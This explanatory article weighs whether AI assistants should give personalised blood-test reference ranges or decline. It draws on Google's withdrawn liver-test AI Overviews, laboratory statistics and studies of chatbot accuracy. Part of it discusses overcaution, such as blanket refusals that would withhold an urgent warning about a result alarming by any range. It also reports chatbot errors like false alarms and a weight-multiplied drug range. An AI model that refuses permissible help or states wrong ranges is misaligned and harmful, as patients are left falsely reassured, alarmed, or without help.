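# Should language models personalise clinical reference ranges or refuse to state them?

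## What a reference range says, and the AI answers Google withdrew in January 2026

A reference range, or reference interval, covers the middle 95% of results from a defined group of healthy people, measured by a given method. Laboratories print one beside most results on a blood report. Its older name, "normal range", is still widely used and can lead people to read its limits as the border between health and disease. Many people now take their results to an AI assistant. Here the term means any product built on a language model that answers the public's questions, including the AI summaries in search engines. Gizmodo's January 2026 article *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* cited OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT a health question.

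Whether a test result is normal can depend on the laboratory, the method and the person's sex, age or ancestry, and an AI assistant often has none of these facts. Its developer has to decide whether it should state a range anyway and, if so, which one.

### The liver test summaries

In January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported on Google's AI Overviews, the short AI-generated texts at the top of a page of search results. When the newspaper searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", it got "masses of numbers, little context" and no allowance for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. The numbers covered the enzymes ALT, AST and ALP, the waste product bilirubin, albumin and total protein. Okpanachi's *Search At Your Own Risk As Google's AI Hallucinates Liver Test* lists these and traces the numbers to the website of Max Healthcare, an Indian hospital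 group.

Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, objected partly to the layout of the Overviews. A liver function test is a collection of different tests, and listing the figures in bold made it easy for readers to miss that these might not be the right figures for their own test. Her more serious complaint, also reported in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, was that the Overviews did not warn that someone with serious liver disease can have normal results. Such a person might then skip a follow-up appointment. The press accounts identify nobody who did so, and the harm that Hebditch and others described is a plausible prediction.

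The Patient Information Forum, a British membership body for people who produce health information, had already raised the complaint with Google. It collected examples from health charities in May 2025 and presented them to the company that July, according to its *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. The collection, *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, includes an entry on the same liver query. The entry describes a summary that was accurate only for adult men, drew on three American sources and one Indian one, and could differ from British values by up to a factor of ten. That looks too large for a difference between healthy populations. The entry names no test, but different units could explain the gap. American laboratories usually report haemoglobin and albumin in grams per decilitre and British ones in grams per litre, so a haemoglobin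 result of 13.5 in the United States would be 135 in Britain.

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the Overviews for that query and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Slight rewordings, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced them. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026) reports that when the technology site TechCrunch tried the rewordings within hours, they no longer produced Overviews, but Google still offered its AI Mode for the same searches. In several cases the top result was the Guardian's article about the removal.

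Google declined to discuss individual removals but said that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google also told Tom's Guide, for *'We work to make broad improvements'*, that many of the newspaper's examples were partial and incomplete, which made the full context hard to judge. Google was responding about a batch of health queries, some on cancer, and did not say whether the liver ranges were among those it considered accurate.

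The numbers Google defended may well have been accurate. A range copied faithfully from a hospital's page can be correct for that hospital's analysers and patients and still mislead a woman in Leeds whose blood was tested elsewhere. The charities were worried about readers like her. Hebditch also complained that Google could shut off one search result without addressing the larger problem. In November 2026, speaking for Liver UK (2026), she said there were still no consistent safeguards to ensure that AI health answers come from reliable sources.

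### How a laboratory makes a range

Timbrell (2024) writes in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that before the 1960s, each laboratory set its own "normal" values from a loosely defined group of its patients. In 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris proposed at a congress that laboratories use proper control subjects instead, and the modern method grew from this proposal.

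A laboratory that follows it first defines who counts as healthy, using medical history, physical examination or other tests, and recruits people who meet the criteria. It should handle and measure their blood the same way as its patients' blood. It then discards outliers, puts the results in order and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The values at the two cuts, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, are the reference limits. If the results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the laboratory can get almost the same limits by taking two standard deviations either side of the mean.

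The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, a US standards body, recommends at least 120 people for each group. ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, explains that a laboratory needs that many to calculate a 90% confidence interval around each limit. One healthy person has a 0.975 chance of a result above the true 2.5th percentile, so the chance that all 120 have one is 0.975¹²⁰, just under 5%. The laboratory can therefore be about 95% sure that its lowest result is below the true limit. A similar calculation shows, with similar confidence, that the seventh-lowest result is above it. The best estimate is at about the third-lowest result. A lower limit that looks precise on a report therefore depends on a handful of people's results, and the true value could lie anywhere between the lowest and the seventh-lowest. Timbrell notes that some specialists think 120 people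 is too few.

Many laboratories borrow a range from the manufacturer or the literature instead of recruiting 120 people, and check it on 20 healthy volunteers. Under the Institute's rule, they keep the range if no more than two of the 20 fall outside it, test again if three or four do, and reject it if five or more do. This check reliably catches only large mismatches. Suppose a borrowed range would flag 15% of the healthy people in a district, three times the intended share. By the binomial formula, there is about a 40% chance that two or fewer of the 20 volunteers would fall outside it and the laboratory would keep the range.

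Even a perfect range leaves 5% of healthy people outside it, because its limits are set to include only 95%. Doctors seldom order one test at a time, and each added test raises the chance of a result outside its range. If the tests are independent, a healthy person has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of staying inside all of 20 ranges, and a 64% chance of at least one flagged result. Some tests in real panels are correlated, as ALT and AST often are, so the true figure is lower than 64%, but a stray flag on a long report is still common in healthy people.

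The choice of 95% has no biological basis. Timbrell reports that Jørgensen and colleagues would set the limit at the 99.9th percentile, which would cut the chance of at least one false abnormal result across ten tests from 40% to 1%. But with wider limits, more people who are ill would have results within the range.

### Why laboratories disagree

The same blood sample can give different results on different machines. Timbrell cites a comparison of five manufacturers' tests for ferritin, the protein that stores iron. Results from Beckman and Roche differed by 31% to 57% at the values where doctors make decisions, even though the industry had already introduced shared standards to make such tests agree. Lee and colleagues measured serum from more than 120 healthy volunteers on Abbott analysers and compared their reference limits with the manufacturer's. For the 13 antibody-based tests, the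 lower limit differed by more than 10% in 85% of cases.

Small details of how a blood sample is collected can affect a reference range as much as the machine that analyses it. Dustin Bunch, writing for ADLM, describes a reference range for chromium that was lower than the results of routine patients. The volunteers used to set the range had given seven tubes of blood, and the chromium tube was filled last, after the first six had washed the chromium off the steel needle. Patients who came in for a chromium test gave only one tube, so their samples contained chromium from the needle.

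Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, yet most published ranges come from white populations. Timbrell thinks doctors have probably underdiagnosed B12 deficiency as a result.

The range that the testing laboratory prints beside a result therefore has an advantage over any general figure from the web, because it applies to the method that produced the result. It may still be based on people quite unlike the patient. But an assistant that quotes a textbook range to someone whose report already includes one is usually giving them worse information than they already have.

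### Limits that mark risk

Some of the cut-offs that doctors use have little to do with the spread of results among healthy people. Ozarda, in *Distinguishing reference intervals and clinical decision limits*, separates a reference range, which describes the typical results of a healthy group, from a decision limit, which experts choose because risk, or the benefit of treatment, changes at that value. To set a decision limit, researchers track patients' outcomes and weigh sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the cut-off flags, against specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

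HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, has both a reference range and a decision limit. Timbrell gives the reference range as 20–42 mmol/mol. The decision limit, the usual cut-off for diagnosing diabetes, is 48 mmol/mol. A person with a result of 45 is above the reference range but below the diabetes cut-off, so "abnormal" and "not diabetic" are both correct.

Personalising a reference range requires different evidence from personalising a decision limit. If healthy members of a group have higher values than other healthy people, the group's reference range is higher too. Its decision limit should change only if there is evidence that risk begins at a different value in that group.

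### One range or several

Levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, differ between men and women, partly because of sex hormones. A laboratory that tests healthy adults of both sexes might arrive at ranges of 130–170 g/L for men and 115–155 g/L for women. These figures are invented but close to real ones. Rochester Regional Health's *Most Common Lab Tests*, for example, gives a typical range for women of 12.0–15.0 g/dL (120–150 g/L). Partitioning means splitting the reference group by sex, age or another characteristic and giving each part its own range. The range for one part, such as adult women, is called a group range.

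A haemoglobin result of 122 g/L is normal for a woman but low for a man, and a doctor would want to know why his was low, since slow bleeding from the bowel is one possible cause. An assistant that quoted a single range wide enough for everybody, 115–170 g/L, would falsely reassure the man by telling him, or letting him conclude, that a result needing action was normal. An assistant that used only the men's range would give the woman a false alarm by calling her healthy result abnormal. Which error a wrong range produces depends on the test. With liver enzymes, the worry is a high value and women's upper limits tend to be lower, so a range that fits only men would tend to reassure women falsely.

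Splitting reference ranges into more groups is expensive, since each new group requires another 120 volunteers. Rappoport and colleagues, in work that Timbrell reviews, compared 50 commonly requested tests across self-identified racial and ethnic groups and found differences in over half of them, yet only one of those tests already had separate ranges. A difference between averages does not by itself justify a split, and statisticians have tests for when it does. Boundaries between groups can also be arbitrary. Bunch gives the example of a child who moves into a new range on their tenth birthday, having hardly changed since the day before. Some relevant facts are temporary. In pregnancy, plasma volume rises and dilutes the blood, so haemoglobin falls, but a result typed into a search box doesn't show that the person is pregnant.

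A result within the reference range does not rule out disease, even when the range is the right one for the patient's group. The laboratory sets the range so that a fixed share of healthy people fall outside it, but does not control how many ill people fall inside, and for some conditions many do. A failing liver makes less urea and failing kidneys clear less of it, so a patient with both can have a urea result in the middle of the range. Timbrell advises further investigation when someone with known liver failure has a normal urea result.

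A person's result can also fall a long way without leaving the range. On the invented figures, a man whose haemoglobin has been 165 g/L for years and is now 135 has lost nearly a fifth of it, and no laboratory would flag him. A personal range, estimated from his earlier results, would show the drop. Timbrell describes the index of individuality, which helps decide when this kind of comparison is better. It divides the variation within one person (together with the imprecision of the test) by the variation between people. When the index is below about 0.6, the change from the last result is likely to be more informative than the range.

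The charities' report says that 20% of people with liver results outside the range have a completely healthy liver, but that share depends on who takes the test. Suppose 600 people are tested, 100 of them have liver disease, and the test catches every case. Of the 500 healthy people, 5%, or 25, also fall outside the range, so 125 people are flagged and one in five of them is healthy. The 20% figure therefore requires at least one in six of the people tested to be ill, and more if the test misses cases. That could be true of patients whose doctors already suspect something. Among people who buy a check-up out of curiosity, a much larger share of the flags would be false.

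A developer can choose among three policies for how an assistant responds to a pasted blood result. The assistant can refuse to state a range and direct the person to the range printed on the lab report or to a clinician, which is roughly what Google did for two searches. It can fit the range to the person, using what it knows or can infer about their sex, age and ancestry, and give one verdict. Or it can give a conditional answer that states the range, its source and the people it applies to, explains what would change the verdict, and asks for any missing information.

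## The case for refusing to state a range

Under a policy of refusal, an assistant states no range of its own and declines to interpret a result that comes without the laboratory's printed range. The argument for this policy has four premises: a range is specific to the laboratory and method used, the assistant usually knows neither, the numbers it recalls change from one answer to the next, and a wrong range can falsely reassure a sick person. If all four hold, the assistant does better to give no number, especially since many people who type in a result are copying it from a report that already shows the right range.

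The first two premises are solid. When someone types "ferritin 28, is that normal?", the assistant can't work out from medical knowledge which manufacturer's test produced the 28, and different manufacturers' ferritin tests give different results. Tools built for laboratories have the same problem. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, warn that an AI model validated in one laboratory may not perform as well in another, because conditions specific to each laboratory affect the data. An assistant that answers the public has less information than those tools do.

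The third premise is a claim about language models, and a team at University Hospital Cologne tested it on a large scale.

### The same question, a thousand times per model

Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) for the reference limits of about 120 laboratory tests. Every prompt described a 30-year-old, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg, and only the patient's sex and the test changed. They told the models to return only the lower limit, the upper limit and the unit. They sent each model every question 1,000 times (100 times per session, in two sessions a day for five days), for a total of 726,000 requests.

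Only about a third of the answers were usable. For 75 of the tests, fewer than 80% of the answers gave the unit in the same form, and the team dropped those tests instead of converting the figures. Some of the differences were trivial, such as "liter" and "litre". Another 8% of all answers were not in the required format. After these and other exclusions, the team had 246,842 ranges for 47 tests. The team suspects the models were least reliable on the dropped tests, in which case the published figures understate the problem.

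The team measured spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The median was 26.5% for the lower limit and 15.8% for the upper. If a model's answers for a lower limit averaged 100 and followed a bell-shaped curve, a coefficient of 26.5% would put about a third of them below 73.5 or above 126.5. The spread also varied greatly between tests, with the middle half of the coefficients running from about 7% to 129% for the lower limit and from 4.5% to 45% for the upper. The patient's sex made no significant difference.

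Answers varied much more for tests that laboratories have standardised poorly. They varied little for blood pH, which is well standardised, and a lot for tumour markers such as CA 19-9. For tests with no harmonisation between laboratories, the coefficient was three times higher at the lower limit than for well-harmonised tests, and more than twice as high at the upper. Meyer and colleagues think the models probably had less good training data for these tests. The published ranges are also likely to differ, and a model that draws on several laboratories' ranges will give varying answers even if each is right for some laboratory. If so, part of the variation comes from the first premise and would remain however good the model's memory became.

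Other errors have no such excuse. When asked about cyclosporin, a drug that transplant patients take to suppress the immune system, one model took a sensible therapeutic range of 50–200 ng/mL and multiplied both ends by the patient's weight, giving 3,500–14,000. A dangerously high level could fall far below that range. Another answer gave the haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, as 0.36–0.45 "%", which is a hundred times too low if read as a percentage.

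The headline figures need care because they pool three models, and at the upper limit GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread was nearly four times GPT-4o's. The coefficient also exaggerates variation when a limit is close to zero. If half the answers put the lower limit for bilirubin at 0.1 mg/dL and half at 0.3, the coefficient is 50%, but doctors rarely worry about low bilirubin. For tests where the danger is a high value, the 15.8% is the better guide. Meyer and colleagues note that even variation of this size exceeds the error laboratories usually allow in their own quality checks.

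One paper concludes in its abstract that developers should restrict chatbots to professional use and train them to refuse to interpret laboratory results when the user has not supplied the reference range.

### The questions patients really ask

That recommendation rests partly on an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Le Chat with physician interpretations*, Meyer, Soleman and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions about blood counts from an online health forum and compared three chatbots' answers with those posted by certified physicians. Depending on the chatbot, between 51% and 64% of answers were appropriate, and between 22% and 33% overestimated the seriousness of the patient's condition. In their 2025 paper, Meyer and colleagues cite this study as evidence that patients often leave out the reference range and that the omission makes errors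 worse.

A missing range cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the physicians were answering the same posts. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* (Niu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the physicians overestimated in only 1.0% of cases. The review also describes the chatbots as better overall, which contradicts the study's own abstract, so the figure needs some caution. A doctor who reads "haemoglobin 118" with no range knows roughly what the range will be and judges the rest of the post accordingly. If physicians can usually answer these questions sensibly without the printed range, its absence is a reason for caution but not always a reason to decline.

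The fourth premise is about false reassurance, but most of the errors in the forum study were false alarms. False alarms also do harm, because they cause worry and unnecessary appointments, but the British Liver Trust feared false reassurance when it criticised Google's liver summaries.

Supplying the range does not guarantee a good interpretation either. In 2023, Cadamuro, Cabitza and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten simulated laboratory reports with ranges and units. According to Niu and colleagues, its comments were broadly correct, but it treated each result in isolation and did not distinguish a value slightly outside its range from one that called for urgent action. For a result showing severe anaemia, it advised seeing a doctor without making clear how serious the result was. That model is now old, but a printed range does nothing to prevent this failing.

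### Do newer models remember better?

All three models in the Cologne experiment are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated it on 2026 models. More recent studies of models in laboratory medicine tend to measure other abilities. For example, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 written cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 and had blinded experts score the answers on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety. The evidence on how consistently current models recall a range is therefore indirect.

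In *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions on current Australian clinical policy, two runs of one model under identical conditions agreed on 276 of 284 items (97.2%). Answers varied more when the questions were reworded. Ten models took that test, and each model's consistency fell between 67% and 93%, although the test had only 15 items. Patients word their questions in different ways, so the figures for rewording are closer to their experience.

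Live web search raised the accuracy of every model in *AusClinBench*, to between 84% and 95%. The researchers had built some questions so that the easiest answer to find online was out of date or came from another country. They expected search to reduce accuracy on these questions, but it did not. This is encouraging, given that Google's liver ranges came from foreign sources.

Reference ranges are harder to look up than policies. Australia has one current policy on a given question, and a good search can find it. But the correct range for ferritin varies with the method and reference group, and a search can't determine which range applies to a number someone has typed into a chat window. Search would help much more if the assistant knew the laboratory's name, because many hospital laboratories publish their ranges online.

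Steadier answers are not necessarily more accurate, and the Cologne team measured only steadiness. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical exam and research questions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent but the least accurate, with 33.0% to 43.5% of its answers correct, and the researchers call such a model "reliably wrong".

The same can happen with a limit. Niu and colleagues describe a version of ChatGPT whose training data did not include the current US reference value for lead in children's blood, 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, down from 5. A model that answered 5 every time would have scored perfectly in the Cologne experiment and falsely reassured the parents of a child with a result of 4. An answer that never varies may even be more dangerous than one that does, because asking twice is one of the few checks an ordinary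 user can make.

Newer models have probably weakened the third premise, but not the first two. Even a model that recalled every published range perfectly would still lack information about whose blood was tested and which machine measured it. Those who favour refusal should base their case more on this missing information than on the model's poor recall.

### Refusing, or asking for the printed range

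Users can often supply missing facts, however. The abstract of the Cologne paper recommends refusal, but in their conclusion Meyer and colleagues suggest that chatbots open to the public should instead notice that the range is missing and ask the user for it. For a developer these are different products, because refusing ends the conversation, while asking lets it continue once the user looks at the report again.

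The experiment cannot show whether models should personalise ranges or refuse to state them, because its prompt allowed only two numbers and a unit. A model could add "this depends on your laboratory" only by breaking the format, and the researchers excluded answers that did so. One excluded answer was about angiotensin-converting enzyme, a test that doctors use mainly in the lung disease sarcoidosis. ChatGPT declined to give a range, explained that the limits depend on the method and the laboratory, and referred the user to the range from the laboratory that had done the test. The researchers went on to recommend almost exactly this behaviour.

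The experiment does show that a bare range from a model's memory is a poor basis for a verdict. Requiring the assistant to have a source for any range would deal with that. The best source is the user's own report, and a web page is a weaker substitute. Current models can quote their sources, but some do so much more reliably than others. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with verbatim quotations. In three runs of the full test, GPT-5.4 scored about 98% for verbatim quotation each time, while GPT-4.1 mini scored between 35% and 39%. With the better model, a reader could at least see where a range came from. A verbatim quotation from an Indian hospital's website would still have given the woman in Leeds the wrong range, but seeing the hospital's name beside it would have given her a reason to doubt it.

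Developers who want models to refuse will probably have to train them to do so or add a rule. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, on 70 questions about an aggressive thyroid cancer and explicitly allowed them to answer "I don't know". None did in 350 answers. The guidelines contained answers to those questions, so declining would often have been wrong. Still, a model that never declines when it has permission is unlikely to decline over a missing range on its own.

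A strict rule would also go too far in some cases. A haemoglobin of 60 g/L is severe anaemia in any adult, whichever analyser produced the number. An assistant that answered "I can't interpret this without your laboratory's range" would withhold an urgent warning because of a detail that could not change it. The laboratory's range matters less the further a result is from its limits.

Decision limits are another exception. Doctors apply the same HbA1c cut-off for diabetes to results from different laboratories, so an assistant can state it without seeing the printed range. The printed range also fits some patients badly, and sending them back to the report does not protect them. A refusal helps people only if they then look at the report or speak to a clinician.

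The evidence therefore supports a narrower policy than the one in the abstract. An assistant should ask for the printed range instead of judging a borderline result against one from memory. It has no good reason to stay silent about a result that would be alarming by any laboratory's range.

### Legal risk

Developers may prefer refusal out of concern for liability more than for patients. If an assistant states a wrong range, someone may hold the company responsible, and a recent German court ruling makes that seem more plausible.

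On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) issued an interim injunction against Google because its AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other firms. The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements because they summarised and evaluated the search results with wording and structure of their own, and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google therefore could not rely on the protection that German and European law gives to companies that merely host or link to other people's content. Each violation of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000.

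Google had argued that users of its AI Overviews could follow the links and check. LG München I accepted that they could, but ruled that authors are normally still liable for a false statement even if readers can find out that it is false. The judges compared the Overviews to newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper. They also noted that nothing in the Overviews hinted that they might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check them. Google told The Decoder that the Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was set to appeal.

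The ruling concerned publishers who sued over false statements about themselves, so a patient given a wrong range would have to bring a different kind of claim and show that the range had caused harm. The court's point about claims found in no source would not apply if the assistant had copied the range accurately from a hospital's website. But the patient could still use the court's reasoning that the company is responsible for its summary as its own statement and cannot pass that responsibility to the linked sites. The judges' remark about missing warnings also suggests that a range given with its source and limitations might be easier to defend than a range alone, so refusal is not the only cautious option, even from a legal standpoint.

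In the United States, regulation depends largely on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a product a medical device. Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act excludes certain software functions from that definition. The exclusion for software that supports clinical decisions covers only tools for health professionals, so a tool that interprets results for consumers does not qualify. Wellness products are also exempt, but Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software*, note that they may not make claims tied to diagnosing or treating disease. An assistant advertised as a way to find out whether a blood count shows anaemia would have trouble qualifying as a wellness product.

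A general-purpose assistant that answers such questions is harder to classify, and the FDA has not settled the matter. It revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI. Some consumer features already operate without review. In 2024, according to MedTech Dive, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

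On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy. In it, FDA staff suggest rating a function on two scales: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The first scale runs from giving information without directing the user to act, to directing the user, to acting autonomously. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the staff also suggest that functions for patients may need tighter controls because lay people are less able to spot errors.

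On the first scale, a range stated with its source would probably count as information that doesn't direct the user. Telling the user "Your result is normal, you don't need to see a doctor" clearly would direct them. If the FDA adopted this scheme, developers would have more reason to avoid reassuring verdicts than to avoid stating ranges.

By early November, the FDA had received hundreds of comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). If the FDA agrees and treats consumer assistants as devices, companies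 will have a stronger motive to refuse to state a range, including in cases like the haemoglobin of 60, where refusing is worse for the patient.

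## The case for fitting the range to the person

Asking someone for the range printed on their report does not help if that range fits them badly. Supporters of personalisation think a model can do better than the report because it can take into account who the patient is. They use "personalisation" for two different proposals. One is for the assistant to pick the right group range, which requires facts such as the person's sex and age. The other is for it to work out a personal range, which requires the person's earlier results.

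### Looking up a group range

In *Lab-AI*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) built an early system for picking the reference range for a patient's group. They complained that the websites where American patients read their results usually show one range for everybody. For red blood cells, they gave ranges of 4.7 to 6.1 million per microlitre for men and 4.2 to 5.4 million for women.

The team copied the "Normal Results" section of each laboratory test article in MedlinePlus, a health encyclopedia run by the US National Library of Medicine. They converted each section into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When a user asks for the normal range of a test, Lab-AI converts the question into a vector too, finds the two closest entries and passes them to a language model, which answers from those entries instead of from memory.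 This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the ranges differ between groups of people, Lab-AI first asks the user multiple-choice questions about the factors that matter. Otherwise it gives the single range straight away.

The researchers tried this on 122 tests. For 82 of them, MedlinePlus had one range for everyone. Among the other 40, the range depended on sex for 22, on age for 16 and on pregnancy for three. A few depended on less common factors, such as whether the patient was an athlete. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 0.948 out of 1 at naming the right factors with the retrieved text, and 0.710 without it. F1 falls both when a model misses a factor and when it adds a wrong one.

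In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the factors in the question, as in "What is the normal range of this test for females over 50?" With retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right range for 211 of 212 questions. Without retrieval, it got 91 right, even though the researchers also accepted answers that matched any of several other reference works.

Retrieval helps with the poor recall that Meyer and colleagues found in Cologne. But Wang and colleagues marked the system against the same MedlinePlus text it had retrieved, so its score of 211 out of 212 shows that it copied accurately, not that the range was right for any patient's laboratory. The American Board of Internal Medicine, for example, starts the men's range for red cells at 4.5 million, while MedlinePlus starts it at 4.7 million. A man with a count of 4.6 million is normal by the first range and low by the second, and knowing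 his sex doesn't determine which one applies. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that ranges vary between laboratories and planned to let patients enter their own laboratory's range.

The system also made some odd mistakes about what to ask. For progesterone, it asked about pregnancy and menstrual cycle phase but not the person's sex. A current model would probably avoid that error, but no model can look up a group range that nobody has published. The MedlinePlus article on aldolase, a muscle enzyme, mentions a slight difference between men and women but gives one range for both.

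### Factors that should not move the range

Many things besides sex and age affect blood results, including smoking, obesity and medicines. To take them into account, an assistant needs correct information about what each one does. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on this with 99 questions about eight common blood tests. Four medically trained experts judged the answers from OpenAI's o1 and a small open model, Llama 3.2.

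The questions were divided equally among the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Association questions were about differences between people, such as whether older smokers have higher HbA1c than younger non-smokers. Intervention questions were about what would happen to a patient's HbA1c if she gave up smoking. Counterfactual questions were about a different past, such as whether her HbA1c would still be 8.2% if she had never smoked.

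The two models together gave 66 answers to each group of questions. A majority of the experts accepted 60 of the intervention answers, 54 of the counterfactual ones and 45 of the association ones. The association questions went worst by these votes, although the paper's abstract names counterfactuals as the weakest area. This is a problem for personalising, because a group range is a claim about how groups differ. One of Llama's answers, for instance, was that 66-year-old male smokers do not have higher levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, than non-smokers.

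Both models are now old, and newer ones would very likely score higher. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can set a range for a particular person, because most of the questions were about the direction of a change. Knowing that creatinine tends to rise with age doesn't tell anyone where to put the upper limit for a 75-year-old.

Before an assistant adjusts a range for a group, it needs to know why that group differs as well as by how much. Men's creatinine is higher than women's largely because men have more muscle, which is harmless, so a separate range makes sense. Smoking, however, can raise HbA1c by making the body less sensitive to insulin. A separate range for smokers would fit them better statistically, but it would label the damage from smoking as normal. Doctors have had the same argument about race adjustments in kidney and lung equations, which medical societies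 have since removed.

### Public opinion on race as an input

Race is probably the most sensitive fact an assistant might ask for, but most people in two recent surveys were willing to let doctors use it. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,750 US adults, conducted in September 2024 and weighted to represent the country. About 80% preferred their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. For a hypothetical cancer risk calculator, 8.8% were uncomfortable with race as an input, compared with 22.3% for zip code and 39.3% for income.

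Among respondents, 31.3% were uncomfortable with the doctor using race without asking, but only 8.3% were uncomfortable if the doctor discussed how and why they were using it. Around 30% of Black and Hispanic respondents wanted race excluded, compared with 17% of white and Asian respondents.

*Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (2026), a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, had similar results. Of the respondents, 87.9% were comfortable with clinicians using race or ethnicity if they explained it, and 12.8% thought that clinicians should never use it. However, between 22.1% and 42.9%, depending on the calculator, disagreed that its categories represented them well. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel with a median age of 32, so these percentages do not describe any country's population.

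Specialists may be less willing than the public to use race-specific equations for lung function. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, cite a survey of 66 American lung specialists in which 9% recommended race-specific equations and 64% preferred equations that average across races. In the multinational survey, 40% of the public preferred the race-specific ones.

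Public approval can't show that an adjustment is accurate, as Diao and colleagues point out. Their questions were also about doctors, and people may feel differently about a chatbot run by a technology company. Still, the gap between 31.3% and 8.3% suggests that an assistant should ask for the person's race and explain why it matters, rather than guess from a name or a turn of phrase.

### A range from a person's own results

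A personal range avoids the argument over categories, because it compares people only with themselves. Whether it is worth having depends on the test, and the usual guide is the index of individuality, which Eugene Harris introduced in 1974. *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) gives the formula as

index = √(CV_A² + CV_I²) ÷ CV_G

The three coefficients of variation measure the test's imprecision (CV_A), the variation in one person's results (CV_I) and the differences between people (CV_G). By convention, a population range works well when the index of individuality is above 1.4 and poorly when it is below 0.6.

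Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, is a good example. In *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) used the records of Israeli outpatients to put its variation at 12.2% within a person and 34.7% between people. The within-person figure comes from ordinary repeat tests, so it already includes the test's imprecision. The index is 12.2 ÷ 34.7, or 0.35.

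Suppose a man's creatinine averages 0.8 mg/dL. His standard deviation is about 0.1, so nearly all of his results should fall between 0.6 and 1.0. The population range for men in the same study is 0.7 to 1.3. If his next result is 1.2, the laboratory will not flag it, although it is four standard deviations above his average. If his creatinine stays at that level, his kidneys have probably lost about a third of their filtering capacity.

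For sodium, the same calculation gives 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. A person who averages 140 mmol/L would have a personal range of about 136 to 144, so they would learn almost nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the population range of 136 to 145.

The thresholds are only a rough guide. The 1999 paper on the index reports several findings at odds with the usual view of them. The index also depends on which patients are in the data. Shah and colleagues found an index of 0.4 for sodium in American intensive care units, far below the Israeli figure. Each patient's sodium was about as steady as an outpatient's, but the patients differed more from one another, most likely because many were seriously ill. The low index doesn't mean that each patient had their own healthy level.

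### Stable blood counts

The best evidence that healthy people have levels of their own comes from the complete blood count, a routine test of red cells, white cells and platelets. In *Haematological setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2025) studied thousands of patients at an academic medical centre and found that each person's values fluctuate around stable "setpoints", and that differences between people's setpoints last at least 20 years. Together, the nine setpoints of a typical healthy adult distinguished that person from 98% of other healthy adults.

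The 2023 preprint *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* describes how the researchers estimated each patient's setpoint. They included patients with at least five blood counts, all from outpatient visits and each more than 30 days from any other blood test. For each type of measurement, they fitted up to three overlapping bell curves to the person's results, so that a few values from a bout of illness would form a separate curve. They took the mean of the largest curve as the setpoint.

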